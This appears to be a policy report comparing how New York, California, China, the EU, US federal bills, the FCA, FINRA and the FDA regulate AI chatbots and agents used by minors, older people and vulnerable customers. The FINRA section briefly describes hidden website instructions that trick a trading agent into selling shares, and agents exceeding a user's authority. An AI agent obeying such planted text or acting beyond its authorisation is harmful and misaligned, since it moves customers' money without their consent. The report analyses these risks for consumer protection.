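The law hardly addresses an agent's ability to act. None of the twelve bans mentions browsing, buying or moving money, so a company could let a fifteen-year-old's agent order a £600 phone without providing a banned feature. But an agent that ordered vodka for the teenager might break the ninth ban, because it would be facilitating unlawful drinking.

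### When the company has not checked a user's age

A company may provide the barred features to a user only if two conditions are met. The user must not be a "covered minor", which the law defines as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. The company must also have used an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. A company that has never checked fails the second condition, even if the user is an adult.

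The restriction on minors also requires adults to prove their age if they want the full product. Suppose a 45-year-old woman in Buffalo uses a chatbot to help manage her diabetes. Unless the company has checked her age, she can use only the version for minors, which can't use on Friday what she told it about her insulin on Monday.

The Business Council (2026), a New York business group, raised this objection to an earlier version of the bill, arguing that the age-check requirement undermined the "actual knowledge" wording and put the features behind a barrier for every user. The objection still applies to the final text, though the "actual knowledge" wording does protect a company that carried out a proper check and got the wrong answer. But if the user later tells the company's support staff that he is fifteen, the company has to restrict him.

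A company could avoid checking ages by withholding the twelve features from everyone in New York. Adults would lose little without some of the features, such as encouraging secrecy. They would lose much more without long-term memory, so most companies will probably check ages instead.

### Age checks, exemptions and fines

The chatbot law borrows its approved age-check methods from the SAFE for Kids Act, New York's 2024 law on social media feeds and night-time notifications for minors. The final rules under that act take effect on 25 January 2027, according to NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, a statement from a technology trade group that opposes them. The chatbot law starts more than three weeks earlier. Until age-check rules are in force, companies must follow a fallback written into the chatbot law itself:

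- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep as little information as is reasonable.
- A user's own statement is enough only if the user claims to be a minor.
- The company must offer more than one method. At least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company.

LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, describes the last requirement as a method that doesn't rely on government identification. The bill is less strict than that, since a company could instead use an outside checker that examines a passport and gives the company only the result.

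The fallback doesn't rule out age prediction. If the attorney general accepts age prediction, most adults may never have to upload anything. But testers who wrote like thirteen-year-olds for a week stayed in ChatGPT's adult version, so it's doubtful that OpenAI's current system guards well enough against circumvention.

In New York, companies may use information collected for an age check only for that purpose, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless another law requires them to keep it. Persona can hold the images it checks for OpenAI for up to seven days, which seems longer than New York allows.

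The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, and those used only for research, technical assistance or improving efficiency, as long as they can't respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally. A general assistant isn't exempt just because a student only asks it about chemistry.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each wrongly treated user counted as one, a company could owe up to $25 million for 1,000 users. If each message counted, the total could be far higher. The enforcement section doesn't give users a right to sue.

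### What a company "actually knows"

New York's age-check rule differs from the usual American approach to children's privacy. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires an online service to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The duty applies to services directed at children, and to other services only when they have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting information from a child. A service for a general audience normally has no duty to check its users' ages.

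This standard protects adults from having to identify themselves, and it protects small websites from liability for children they had no reason to suspect were using them. It also gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages. A service knows it has a child user once a ten-year-old enters a date of birth, but if it never asks, it may not know even when half its users are in primary school. Some proposals would therefore also cover companies that should have known from the circumstances that children were using their services.

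A standard based on what a company knows is harder to apply to chatbots. When a child types "I'm eleven", a computer has processed the statement, but no employee may have read it. A company that analyses conversations to estimate age would find it harder to claim ignorance than one that stores them unread. Figueira and colleagues' suspicion of "willful ignorance" matters here because a knowledge-based rule can reward a company for ignoring its own model's inferences.

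### California

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Its rules for minors apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor, but it doesn't require operators to check ages.

Some of the law's duties apply whatever the user's age. The company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that the company must publish this procedure and report the number of crisis referrals to the state each year, without personal information. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the statute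 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", so a simple keyword filter probably won't be enough.

California Legislature's *CA SB243* adds duties towards a user "that the operator knows is a minor". The operator must tell the minor that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

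A fourteen-year-old who claims to be 30 may therefore miss the break reminders but still gets the crisis referral. This division is sensible because seeing a helpline number barely inconveniences an adult. The extra protections for minors are also much weaker than New York's. A chatbot can still tell a lonely teenager that it missed her, as long as it reminds her every three hours that it is AI.

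Unlike New York's law, SB 243 gives some users a right to sue. They must show that a company's failure to comply injured them, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*.

California went further in September 2026. Under a new law, chatbot developers must work out how their products could harm children, set out what they have done to remove those dangers, and have an independent auditor check them. Gluck told LaCasse that the law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires better parental controls. California examines how a company manages risk, while New York lists what the chatbot must not do. New York's approach is easier to understand but may go out of date faster.

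### China

China's rules on human-like AI services apply to systems that imitate a person's character and communicate emotionally with users. They treat minors and older people as groups that need special protection. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026.

The draft required companies to get a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship. They also had to provide a mode for minors in which guardians could receive warnings, block particular characters, and limit time and spending. If a company suspected that a user was a minor, it had to switch the account to this mode and offer a way to appeal. This resembles OpenAI's age prediction, except that the state required it. The final measures reportedly go further and bar companies from offering minors virtual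 relatives or romantic partners.

Under the draft, companies had to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and had to notify that contact if the user's life, health or property was in danger. The draft also banned services that imitated an older user's relatives. The final wording on older people may differ.

An emergency contact could help a widow whose companion app detects that she is about to send her savings to a stranger. But the ban on imitating relatives would stop her from talking to a simulation of her late husband, even if she understood that it was one. This age limit treats a healthy 70-year-old as needing more protection than a grieving 40-year-old. Under the draft, companies were also expected to monitor users' emotions and dependence on the service, which requires examining everyone's conversations.

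### The European Union

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans the use of an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting that person's behaviour, and the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

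Article 5 forbids companies from exploiting a person's vulnerability, but it doesn't require them to exclude vulnerable people. Excluding them might itself raise questions under equality law. If a shopping agent learns that a user is behind on his rent and pressures him into a loan at a ruinous rate, the company can break the law even if it never intended to harm him, because the effect is enough. Another agent could explain the same loan to him accurately, and even help him apply, without exploiting his debts.

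The Act's list of vulnerabilities is narrower than the one in British financial guidance. In its 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the European Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a social or economic situation, but treats loneliness as something anyone may experience. A companion app that exploits a lonely user might still break the Act's separate ban on manipulation. For a large company, breaking either ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

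Article 9 of the Act imposes a milder duty. It requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to consider whether their systems are likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A company might respond by changing the design for everyone, adding human review or restricting one group. Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, and the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk duties, originally due to start in August 2026.

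### The GUARD Act in Congress

The United States has no federal law that bars minors from AI companions. The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would do so. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), and reported an amended version to the full Senate on 11 May. The Senate had not voted on it by the end of June and doesn't appear to have done so since. The bill would also need to pass the House and be signed by the president.

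The first version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) required every chatbot user to open an account and verify their age. The version amended in committee requires this only for users of AI companions, which it defines as chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or emotional interaction. To meet the definition, a chatbot must also express attachment, engage with users' emotional disclosures, or have a persistent character that claims to be a sentient, fictional or social being.

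On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the users proved that they were adults. Companies could accept identification, or age information from a bank, phone or app store account if it came from verified identification, but not a birthday that the user typed in. They would have to repeat the checks periodically and bar anyone they found to be under 18. The maximum penalty would be $250,000 per violation, ten times New York's maximum.

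The narrower definition may still cover some general assistants, since many people tell ChatGPT about a divorce or a bereavement. Ambrose (2026), in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, calls the bill a ban that would keep children off chatbots entirely. That seems too strong for the amended version, but a cautious company might block children anyway if it couldn't tell whether the definition covered its product.

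Other federal proposals have stalled between the two chambers. The House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, reports that it left out a duty of care that senators consider essential. A Senate committee later advanced four other proposals, including some on chatbots. States have moved faster, and LaCasse counts 12 that had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July. Some states have separate rules on AI therapy. The GUARD Act would leave state laws in place if they protected users at least as well as it does.

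### Free speech and age checks

Opponents argue that age checks violate the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak. An adult who has to show a passport before reading something may decide not to read it, especially if the subject is embarrassing. Minors have free speech rights too, though states can restrict their access to some material that adults may see.

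The result often depends on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a state may keep such material from minors and may therefore require proof of age. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny because it considered the burden on adults incidental. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law should have faced strict scrutiny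 because it burdened speech adults have a right to see.

This ruling helps New York defend age checks for sexually explicit chatbot content, but it helps much less with opinions, flattery or questions about feelings, which states have no general power to keep from minors. New York could argue that it is regulating the design of a product. In May 2025, in a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case later settled, leaving the question open.

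Courts have disagreed about age checks on social media, which carries far more lawful speech than a pornography site. A federal court permanently blocked Louisiana's law in December 2025 (Biometric Update, *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback from Big Tech’s legal*, 2025), and the state appealed. In that appeal, NetChoice (2026) argues that requiring a parent's consent restricts minors' access to speech. The ACLU's brief (2026) stresses the range of protected expression that minors and adults find on social media.

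In Arkansas, a court temporarily blocked another law on minors' use of social media. Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins in Arkansas but faces forever war against age assurance* quotes the court's finding that most of NetChoice's free speech claims would probably succeed "even under intermediate scrutiny", the easier test for states to meet. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its social media law while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. A federal appeals court later let Florida enforce a similar law during its own case.

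In November 2026, NetChoice sued to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January* (2026) describes a challenge to the rules on personalised feeds and overnight alerts, not to the chatbot law. If the court also blocked the age-check rules, chatbot companies would still have to follow the fallback in the chatbot law. A later challenge to the chatbot law might succeed only in part, because that law requires courts to keep whatever remains valid. A court could therefore strike down the ban on expressing opinions but keep the ban on promoting suicide.

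## What must financial firms do when vulnerable customers use AI agents?

Banks and brokers already have duties towards customers who struggle to manage their money, although New York's chatbot law doesn't mention moving money. British firms must aim for good results for these customers, however the customers deal with them. Depending on the case, this can require a firm to limit an AI agent or to make it available. American brokers are allowed, but not required, to pause a transaction when they suspect that someone is exploiting an older or impaired customer.

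### The Consumer Duty and the vulnerability guidance

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Their products must meet customers' needs and give fair value, and their communications must help customers make informed decisions. Firms must also avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives.

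The 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers (FG21/1) gives more detail. Firms don't have to take any specific step it describes, but the FCA may use it in an enforcement case to help judge whether a firm could have known its conduct fell short.

The FCA wrote both documents before agents could manage anyone's savings, so firms have to work out how the documents apply to agents. A bank that plans to offer a savings agent should find out which vulnerabilities are common among the customers likely to use it. If many are retired, some will have poor memory or eyesight, and the bank should test the agent with such people before launch. After launch, the bank should watch for signs that a customer is struggling, such as giving the agent the same instruction three times, and make it easy for customers to mention a difficulty.

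When someone needs help, the bank should adapt the service, perhaps with shorter explanations or a call from staff. According to the current summary of the FCA's guidance, firms should also tell customers how somebody else can represent them. In the full version, the FCA suggests avoiding the word "vulnerable" in these conversations, since customers may not want the label.

A bank can fail customers by letting an agent act for them when they can't follow what it is doing. For example, a man with a brain injury may accept every proposal the agent makes, including one that locks his rent money in an account for two years. The bank could have foreseen this. But if it responds by taking the agent away from every customer with a brain injury, it may fail a woman who relied on the agent to pay her bills on time and now pays late fees that other customers avoid.

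### How much the agent decides

Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, examined how well these duties work as agents do more. The FCA's board commissioned this report, known as the Mills Review, but its recommendations don't bind the regulator. The review describes five roles a customer can have, with the agent's autonomy increasing down the table.

| Customer's role | Example of what the agent does |
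|---|---|
| Operator | Summarises the terms of an account |
| Collaborator | Compares savings accounts while the customer refines the search |
| Consultant | Builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences |
| Approver | Prepares a transfer for the customer to approve |
| Observer | Acts within limits set in advance and keeps a log |

When the customer is an operator, collaborator or consultant, a person still makes each decision, and Mills considers the Duty straightforward to apply. The Duty becomes harder to apply once the agent acts. An observer may have agreed to the arrangement only once, months before a particular transfer. The agent may also make thousands of small decisions, so the firm can't easily show that the customer understood them. Money may be gone before the customer notices.

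A customer with memory loss may forget why the agent proposed a transfer and still press "yes". The bank then has a record of consent, but it is weak evidence that the customer understood the transfer.

Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults for the review, and 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI system that made recommendations about their finances. The share fell to 30% for a system that acted but asked permission each time, and to 20% for one that acted alone on preset instructions or goals. Among people who already used AI, 28% would use a system that acted alone. The survey asked about hypothetical products, but the answers suggest that firms will find customers for such agents.

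The survey also sorted people by their confidence in using AI and their awareness of its limits. Mills calls 7% of adults "over reliant". They doubt their own ability to use AI, but trust it not to mislead them or to say when it doesn't know something. Another 19% are just as trusting but feel confident. If a bank restricted only customers who seemed unsure of their ability to use AI, it would miss nearly three-quarters of those who overlook AI's limits. A bank couldn't easily identify either group from an account anyway, because the survey identified them by their answers to questions about attitudes.

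Many other people may miss out on useful help. Almost a quarter of adults told Yonder that nothing would encourage them to use AI to manage their money, and this group was generally older and had lower incomes. Mills warns firms not to exclude people from AI support that could help them. Only 45% of people with low financial capability agree that they have suitable ways to contact a financial firm when they need to, compared with 65% of all adults. An agent that explains an overdraft letter could therefore help them more than it would help most customers.

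Firms also have to keep other service channels open for people who can't or won't use AI. A bank that closed its telephone line after launching an agent would exclude these customers even if it let everyone use the agent.

### Agents from outside the firm

The Consumer Duty applies to regulated financial firms, so it doesn't normally cover a general chatbot that someone asks about a pension. About 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, according to Mills, but only about two in five people can correctly identify what protection they would have. Debt advisers told the review that some clients had received wrong information from a chatbot and were hard to steer back to a safer plan.

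An AI company may need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) once its agent does more than give information. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some of these products may need authorisation at launch, while others may need it later as they gain functions.

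*FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that a regulated firm's obligations remain with the firm and its senior managers and can't be passed to the software. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). That doesn't mean the limits must be the same for everyone, and a sensible limit for one customer may be far too high for another.

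A customer's own agent can also hide signs of vulnerability that a bank is supposed to recognise. A cashier may notice that a man has asked the same question twice in ten minutes. If his agent contacts the bank for him, it writes clearly, remembers the password and never repeats itself, so the bank may not notice that he is becoming less able to manage. An occasional phone call to customers who have delegated nearly everything would help, though some would find it intrusive.

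### Vulnerability scores and health data

To adapt its service, a bank has to record something about the customer. In March 2026, the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, issued a joint statement on how to do this lawfully. The FCA and ICO (2026) describe one firm that analysed transactions and chats to score each customer for potential vulnerability, then used the score to change the support it offered them. Another firm let customers type their circumstances into a box in its app.

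The text box works only if customers know that something is wrong and say so. The score can find people who say nothing, but the joint statement doesn't give the score's error rate.

A firm needs a lawful basis, such as consent or a legal obligation, to process any personal data. To process health data, it must also meet a separate condition. A score that amounts to a record of suspected dementia would probably count as health data. The firm can meet the separate condition by getting the customer's explicit consent or by relying on substantial public interest, which requires it to meet one of 23 conditions in the Data Protection Act 2018.

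Two of these conditions may suit a bank, one for safeguarding children and individuals at risk and one for protecting the economic well-being of certain individuals. They are useful because a customer with memory loss may be unable to give valid consent to the bank recording it. The bank must still keep only the minimum information it needs, keep it accurate and up to date, and delete it when it is no longer necessary.

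A bank can often record the help a customer needs instead of a diagnosis. Staff can act on a note such as "Ring before paying anyone new", and it remains useful if a suspected diagnosis turns out to be wrong. "Possible Alzheimer's" reveals something far more sensitive and gives staff no guidance on how to help.

Further safeguards apply when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The firm must tell customers about such decisions, give them a simple way to ask for a person to intervene and to challenge the result, and check regularly that the system works as intended. If the decision uses health data, the firm must also meet an extra condition, such as explicit consent. Automatically blocking someone's access to their savings would almost certainly count as significant, while changing the text size in an app hardly would. Turning off an agent could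 be significant, depending on how much the customer relied on it.

The firm should also assess the risks before it starts. The ICO requires a data protection impact assessment when a firm uses health data to decide who can have a service, as it would if it targeted a restriction at customers with memory loss.

### Checking results by group

A rule can exclude vulnerable customers without mentioning vulnerability. The FCA and ICO describe a lender that compared its rejected credit applications with the support needs applicants had reported. It found that it was automatically declining customers with mobility needs at a high rate because one of its rules rejected people whose main income was state benefits. The lender then reviewed the rule.

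The lender found the problem only because it had recorded support needs and could compare outcomes. Under the Consumer Duty, firms are expected to do this kind of monitoring. They don't have to collect new data on protected characteristics such as ethnicity for this, but they should use the data they already have where possible. Equality law may also apply when a rule puts disabled customers at a disadvantage.

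A bank that restricts an AI agent should count what the affected customers lose as well as the harm they avoid. Suppose that turning off a savings agent reduces fraud losses among customers with memory problems by an average of £30 a year, but they earn an average of £150 less interest because they stay in accounts with lower rates. If the bank measured only fraud, it would consider the restriction a success, although these customers would be £120 a year worse off on average. The bank also needs to look at large losses separately, because the restriction could have saved one person from losing everything and the average wouldn't show it.

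Small samples of cases won't reveal much about an agent. One firm told its board that it checked at least 20 cases a month involving vulnerable customers. If an agent made a serious mistake in 1% of cases, a random sample of 20 would contain no serious mistakes about 82% of the time. Even after a year of such samples, there would be a 9% chance that the firm had seen none. Software can check every case for obvious problems, such as a transfer that leaves too little for the rent, so staff can concentrate on the cases that need judgement.

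### Holds and trusted contacts in the United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms, lets brokers delay suspicious transactions for certain customers. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* covers everyone aged 65 or over, as well as younger adults if the broker reasonably believes that a mental or physical impairment prevents them from protecting their own interests.

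Age or impairment isn't enough for a hold. The broker must also reasonably believe that someone has exploited the customer financially, is doing so, or has tried or will try to. It can then stop a withdrawal or a trade, which leaves the rest of the account working. The procedure has several steps:

1. A person with a supervisory, compliance or legal role authorises the hold. The broker can use software to raise the alarm but needs a named type of employee to make the decision.
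2. The broker immediately starts an internal review.
3. Within two business days, it tells the trusted contact and everyone authorised to trade on the account, and gives the reason. It can leave out anyone it suspects of the exploitation.
4. The hold ends after 15 business days unless the review supports the suspicion, in which case the broker can add 10 more.
5. If the broker has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court, it can add another 30.

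The maximum is therefore 55 business days, or 11 weeks, unless an authority or court changes it. The rule lets brokers place a hold without breaching certain other FINRA rules, provided they do it properly, but it doesn't require them to place one. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, argues that brokers should have to act, because its members often see losses that a hold could have prevented. But the American Securities Association, an industry group, warned that long holds could lock older people out of their accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026).

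Both concerns are reasonable. A short hold on one strange withdrawal usually does the customer little harm, so there is a good case for requiring it when the evidence is strong. But an 11-week hold could stop someone from paying for a care home.

In August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, to approve an optional delay of up to 10 business days for suspected fraud against customers of any age. FINRA also wants to raise the maximum hold for older and impaired customers to 145 business days (29 weeks) when authorities need longer to investigate. The comment period ended on 30 September (FINRA, *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval*), and the SEC doesn't appear to have decided yet.

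A separate rule, 4512, requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each customer's account. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* introduced this duty together with the original power to hold withdrawals, and both took effect in February 2018. AltsWire's *FINRA proposes changes to combat fraud and protect senior investors* explains that the contact has no power of attorney and can't make transactions. This makes it easier for a customer to give the role to a friend.

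Only 42% of investors had named a trusted contact in a 2024 survey, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*. Nearly half of the others said they would do so if asked. Some brokers don't explain in writing when they might call the contact, and NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, wants FINRA to fix this. Investors may be more willing to name someone if they know the broker won't call that person about every bad trade.

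### When a customer's own agent places the order

Since May 2026, the American broker Robinhood (2026) has let customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account. The agent can spend only what the customer puts into that account, and the customer gets a notification of each trade. The Information reports that agents can carry out a strategy without a human approving each transaction. By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, so at most about one in 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had one.

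Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents. The customer sets a spending limit and can choose to approve every purchase. These protections are available to all customers, but each customer decides how strict they are, so someone with poor judgement may set a high limit and turn approvals off.

Robinhood warns that agentic trading may not suit every investor, but says that it doesn't supervise or monitor the agents customers connect, and that customers bear all the risk. If a trade looks wrong, its staff can examine what the customer asked for and what the agent did, which may help settle a dispute but happens only after the trade.

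A disclaimer between Robinhood and its customer doesn't cancel FINRA's rules. The rules still cover a 70-year-old brokerage customer who trades through an agent, so the broker can place a hold if it has grounds. Whether it has grounds depends on who is causing the harm. FINRA defines exploitation as the wrongful or unauthorised taking or use of a customer's assets, or an attempt by a person to get control of them through deception, intimidation or undue influence.

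If a fraudster persuades the customer to have his agent sell shares and send the money abroad, the broker can hold the withdrawal, just as it could if the customer had acted himself. The broker can probably also hold it if a criminal hides instructions on a website that trick the agent into making the sale, since the customer never authorised the sale.

The rule doesn't help a customer who damages his own finances. A customer with early dementia might tell the agent to make risky trades, forget the account exists and lose half his savings. Nobody has exploited him, so the broker has no basis for a hold. An honest mistake by the agent, such as selling the wrong shares, probably falls outside the rule too. With agents, these problems may be more common than exploitation. Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI* includes agents that exceed a user's authority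 among the risks FINRA has identified, but the power to place holds predates such agents.

Holds also work better for withdrawals than for trades. An agent can complete a trade in seconds, long before an employee can form the reasonable belief needed for a hold, but the proceeds then stay in the account, and the broker can still block their withdrawal. Purchases on the agent's credit card seem to fall outside the rule, because a bank issues the card and the rule covers accounts at FINRA's member firms.

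Opening a new account for an agent can weaken the protection a trusted contact provides. Brokers currently record trusted contacts account by account, so a customer who named her brother years ago may have nobody listed for the account her agent uses. FINRA's proposal to let a customer's choice of trusted contact apply to all her accounts would fix this.

Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers were questioning the SEC about investor protection after Robinhood opened its accounts to agents. In September, Robinhood began offering trading agents to millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A broker that provides the agent has a weaker argument for leaving all supervision to the customer.

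### A saver with memory loss

Joan, an invented customer of a British bank, is 76 and has £40,000 in an account that pays 1% interest. She has asked staff the same question three times this week and reported one of her own payments as fraud. She now wants the bank's agent to manage her savings. Other accounts pay 4%, so moving the money could earn her an extra £1,200 a year.

The bank shouldn't assume she has dementia, because an infection, a new medicine or grief can also affect memory. A member of staff should ask her what she finds difficult and explain what the agent would do. The law in England and Wales requires the bank to presume she can make this decision unless there is evidence that she can't. If she still doesn't understand after a clear explanation, she can't properly authorise the agent, and the bank needs to deal with someone who has legal authority to act for her.

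Refusing to let the customer use the agent prevents it from making a mistake with her money, but may cost her £1,200 a year. She may also connect an outside agent that the bank can't control. If she understands the arrangement, the bank could limit the agent instead, so a complete refusal would be hard to defend as a good outcome.

**Approving each action** works well for rare decisions. Moving her savings to a better account might need one approval a year, and the bank could show her the amount, the interest rate and how soon she could get the money back. It could ask again the next day before the agent acts. If she doesn't remember the proposal, a member of staff should ring her. Approval works badly for frequent small payments, which she may accept out of habit. A fraudster on the phone can also tell her which button to press.

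**Spending limits.** A limit protects her even when she approves something she shouldn't. But a cap of £200 a week would still let £10,400 leave in a year, more than a quarter of her savings. The bank should therefore set a yearly cap as well, and let the agent pay only people she already pays, up to the usual amounts. Transfers between accounts in her own name don't reduce her savings, but a two-year fixed account could tie up money she needs for care, so the agent should use only accounts with instant access.

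Joan could name her daughter as a trusted contact and agree which events would trigger an alert, such as a first payment to a stranger. The daughter wouldn't need to see the balance. She might recognise the payee as the new gardener, or realise that her mother is talking to a fraudster. An alert doesn't stop a payment, so the bank should delay it until somebody has spoken to Joan. The bank should also leave the daughter out if she seems to be taking Joan's money.

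The bank should combine the last three. The agent could watch interest rates all year, move savings after Joan has confirmed on two separate days, and pay her regular bills within the limits. New payees would go to a member of staff, and her daughter would hear about anything unusual. Joan would keep most of the £1,200, and the main drawback would be some delay, which matters little for savings.

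The bank should review the arrangement with her every few months and can remove the limits if her memory recovers. If her memory gets worse, even two confirmations may not show that she understands what she is approving. Staff should therefore suggest early that she consider a lasting power of attorney, which lets someone she chooses manage her finances. She can make one only while she has the mental capacity.

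## What must health services do when patients at higher risk use AI?

An American broker can pause a withdrawal only after it suspects exploitation, but medical regulation starts before a product is sold. A company that wants to sell a treatment device in the United States usually has to state which patients the device is for and give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it works for them. The FDA hasn't reviewed the general chatbots that people ask about their health, because their makers don't present them as medical devices.

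### Devices for a stated group of patients

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its purpose, from its indications for use, which name the patients and conditions it treats. For example, the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a smartphone app, in 2024 for adults aged 22 and over who have major depression, already take an antidepressant and are under a clinician's care. It is not indicated for a 19-year-old, or for a 40-year-old who takes no antidepressant.

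The FDA can also require warnings, clinical testing and a prescription. If a device needs a prescription, a clinician sees the patient first and can notice, for instance, that the patient's low mood began with heavy drinking. To sell a device over the counter, the manufacturer has to show that people can use it safely without seeing a clinician first.

These limits restrict companies more than doctors, who can generally prescribe a device to someone outside the stated group. Doctors can still see from the indication that the FDA hasn't judged the device safe and effective for that patient.

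### Why this doesn't reach a general chatbot

Software is a medical device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the body. The FDA judges this intention from the company's claims and the product's design and distribution. A man with bipolar disorder can ask a general assistant whether to stop taking lithium, and the answer may affect him as much as advice from a medical app. But a company that offers the assistant for general information probably doesn't have to state which patients can safely rely on it.

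In January 2026 the FDA revised two documents that help companies decide whether their software needs FDA review, but the revisions did little to close this gap.

**Wellness products.** The FDA doesn't intend to examine low-risk products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle. Under its *General Wellness* policy (2026), an app can claim that tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". The policy doesn't cover an app that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder, even though the same anxious person might download either one.

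The FDA judges whether a wellness product is low risk by asking whether it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. Its examples of such technology are lasers and radiation, which are little help in judging the risk of a chatbot that agrees with a delusion. The main change in January was to let wearable sensors estimate values such as blood pressure for wellness purposes. The sensors may suggest seeing a professional if a reading is unusual but may not name a disease.

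This policy could discourage a wellness app from checking who its users are. An app that screened users for depression to turn away people with severe depression would be doing something medical, and might need FDA review. Skipping the screening would reduce the company's regulatory risk but leave those people in more danger.

Excluding patients can even help a product count as a wellness product. FDA gives the example of a wearable glucose monitor with a warning that people with diabetes should not use it. The exclusion helps its claims qualify as general wellness claims, but the monitor fails the low-risk test because its tiny needles pierce the skin.

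American law does not count some software that advises health professionals as a medical device, provided the professional can review the reasons for the advice. The FDA used to treat software that gave a doctor a single recommendation as a device. Under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such a program could therefore suggest one antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

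The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients or their carers, which the FDA says meets the definition of a device. This appears to include ChatGPT, though that also depends on the company's intention, and the FDA already chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software for patients. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision wasn't a fundamental move towards deregulation.

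### The committee's imaginary therapy chatbot

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers how it should regulate AI therapy. No company had an authorised product to discuss, so the FDA used a hypothetical one. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), it was a prescription chatbot that imitated a human therapist and treated major depression in adults aged 22 and over who weren't in therapy. The hypothetical patient was tearful under growing stress and had repeatedly refused to see a therapist, but was willing to try software.

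The FDA then varied what the chatbot did and who could use it. The table combines that summary with the approved minutes, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

| Version of the chatbot | Committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescribed to adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, with substantial risks to control |
| Sold without prescription to people with diagnosed depression | Much riskier; conceivable only for mild cases |
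| Sold without prescription, and diagnoses depression itself | Riskier again |
| Sold without prescription, and diagnoses and treats several conditions involving sadness | Riskiest of the versions without prescription |
| Prescribed to people aged 21 or under | Substantially riskier than for adults; needs large trials in young people |

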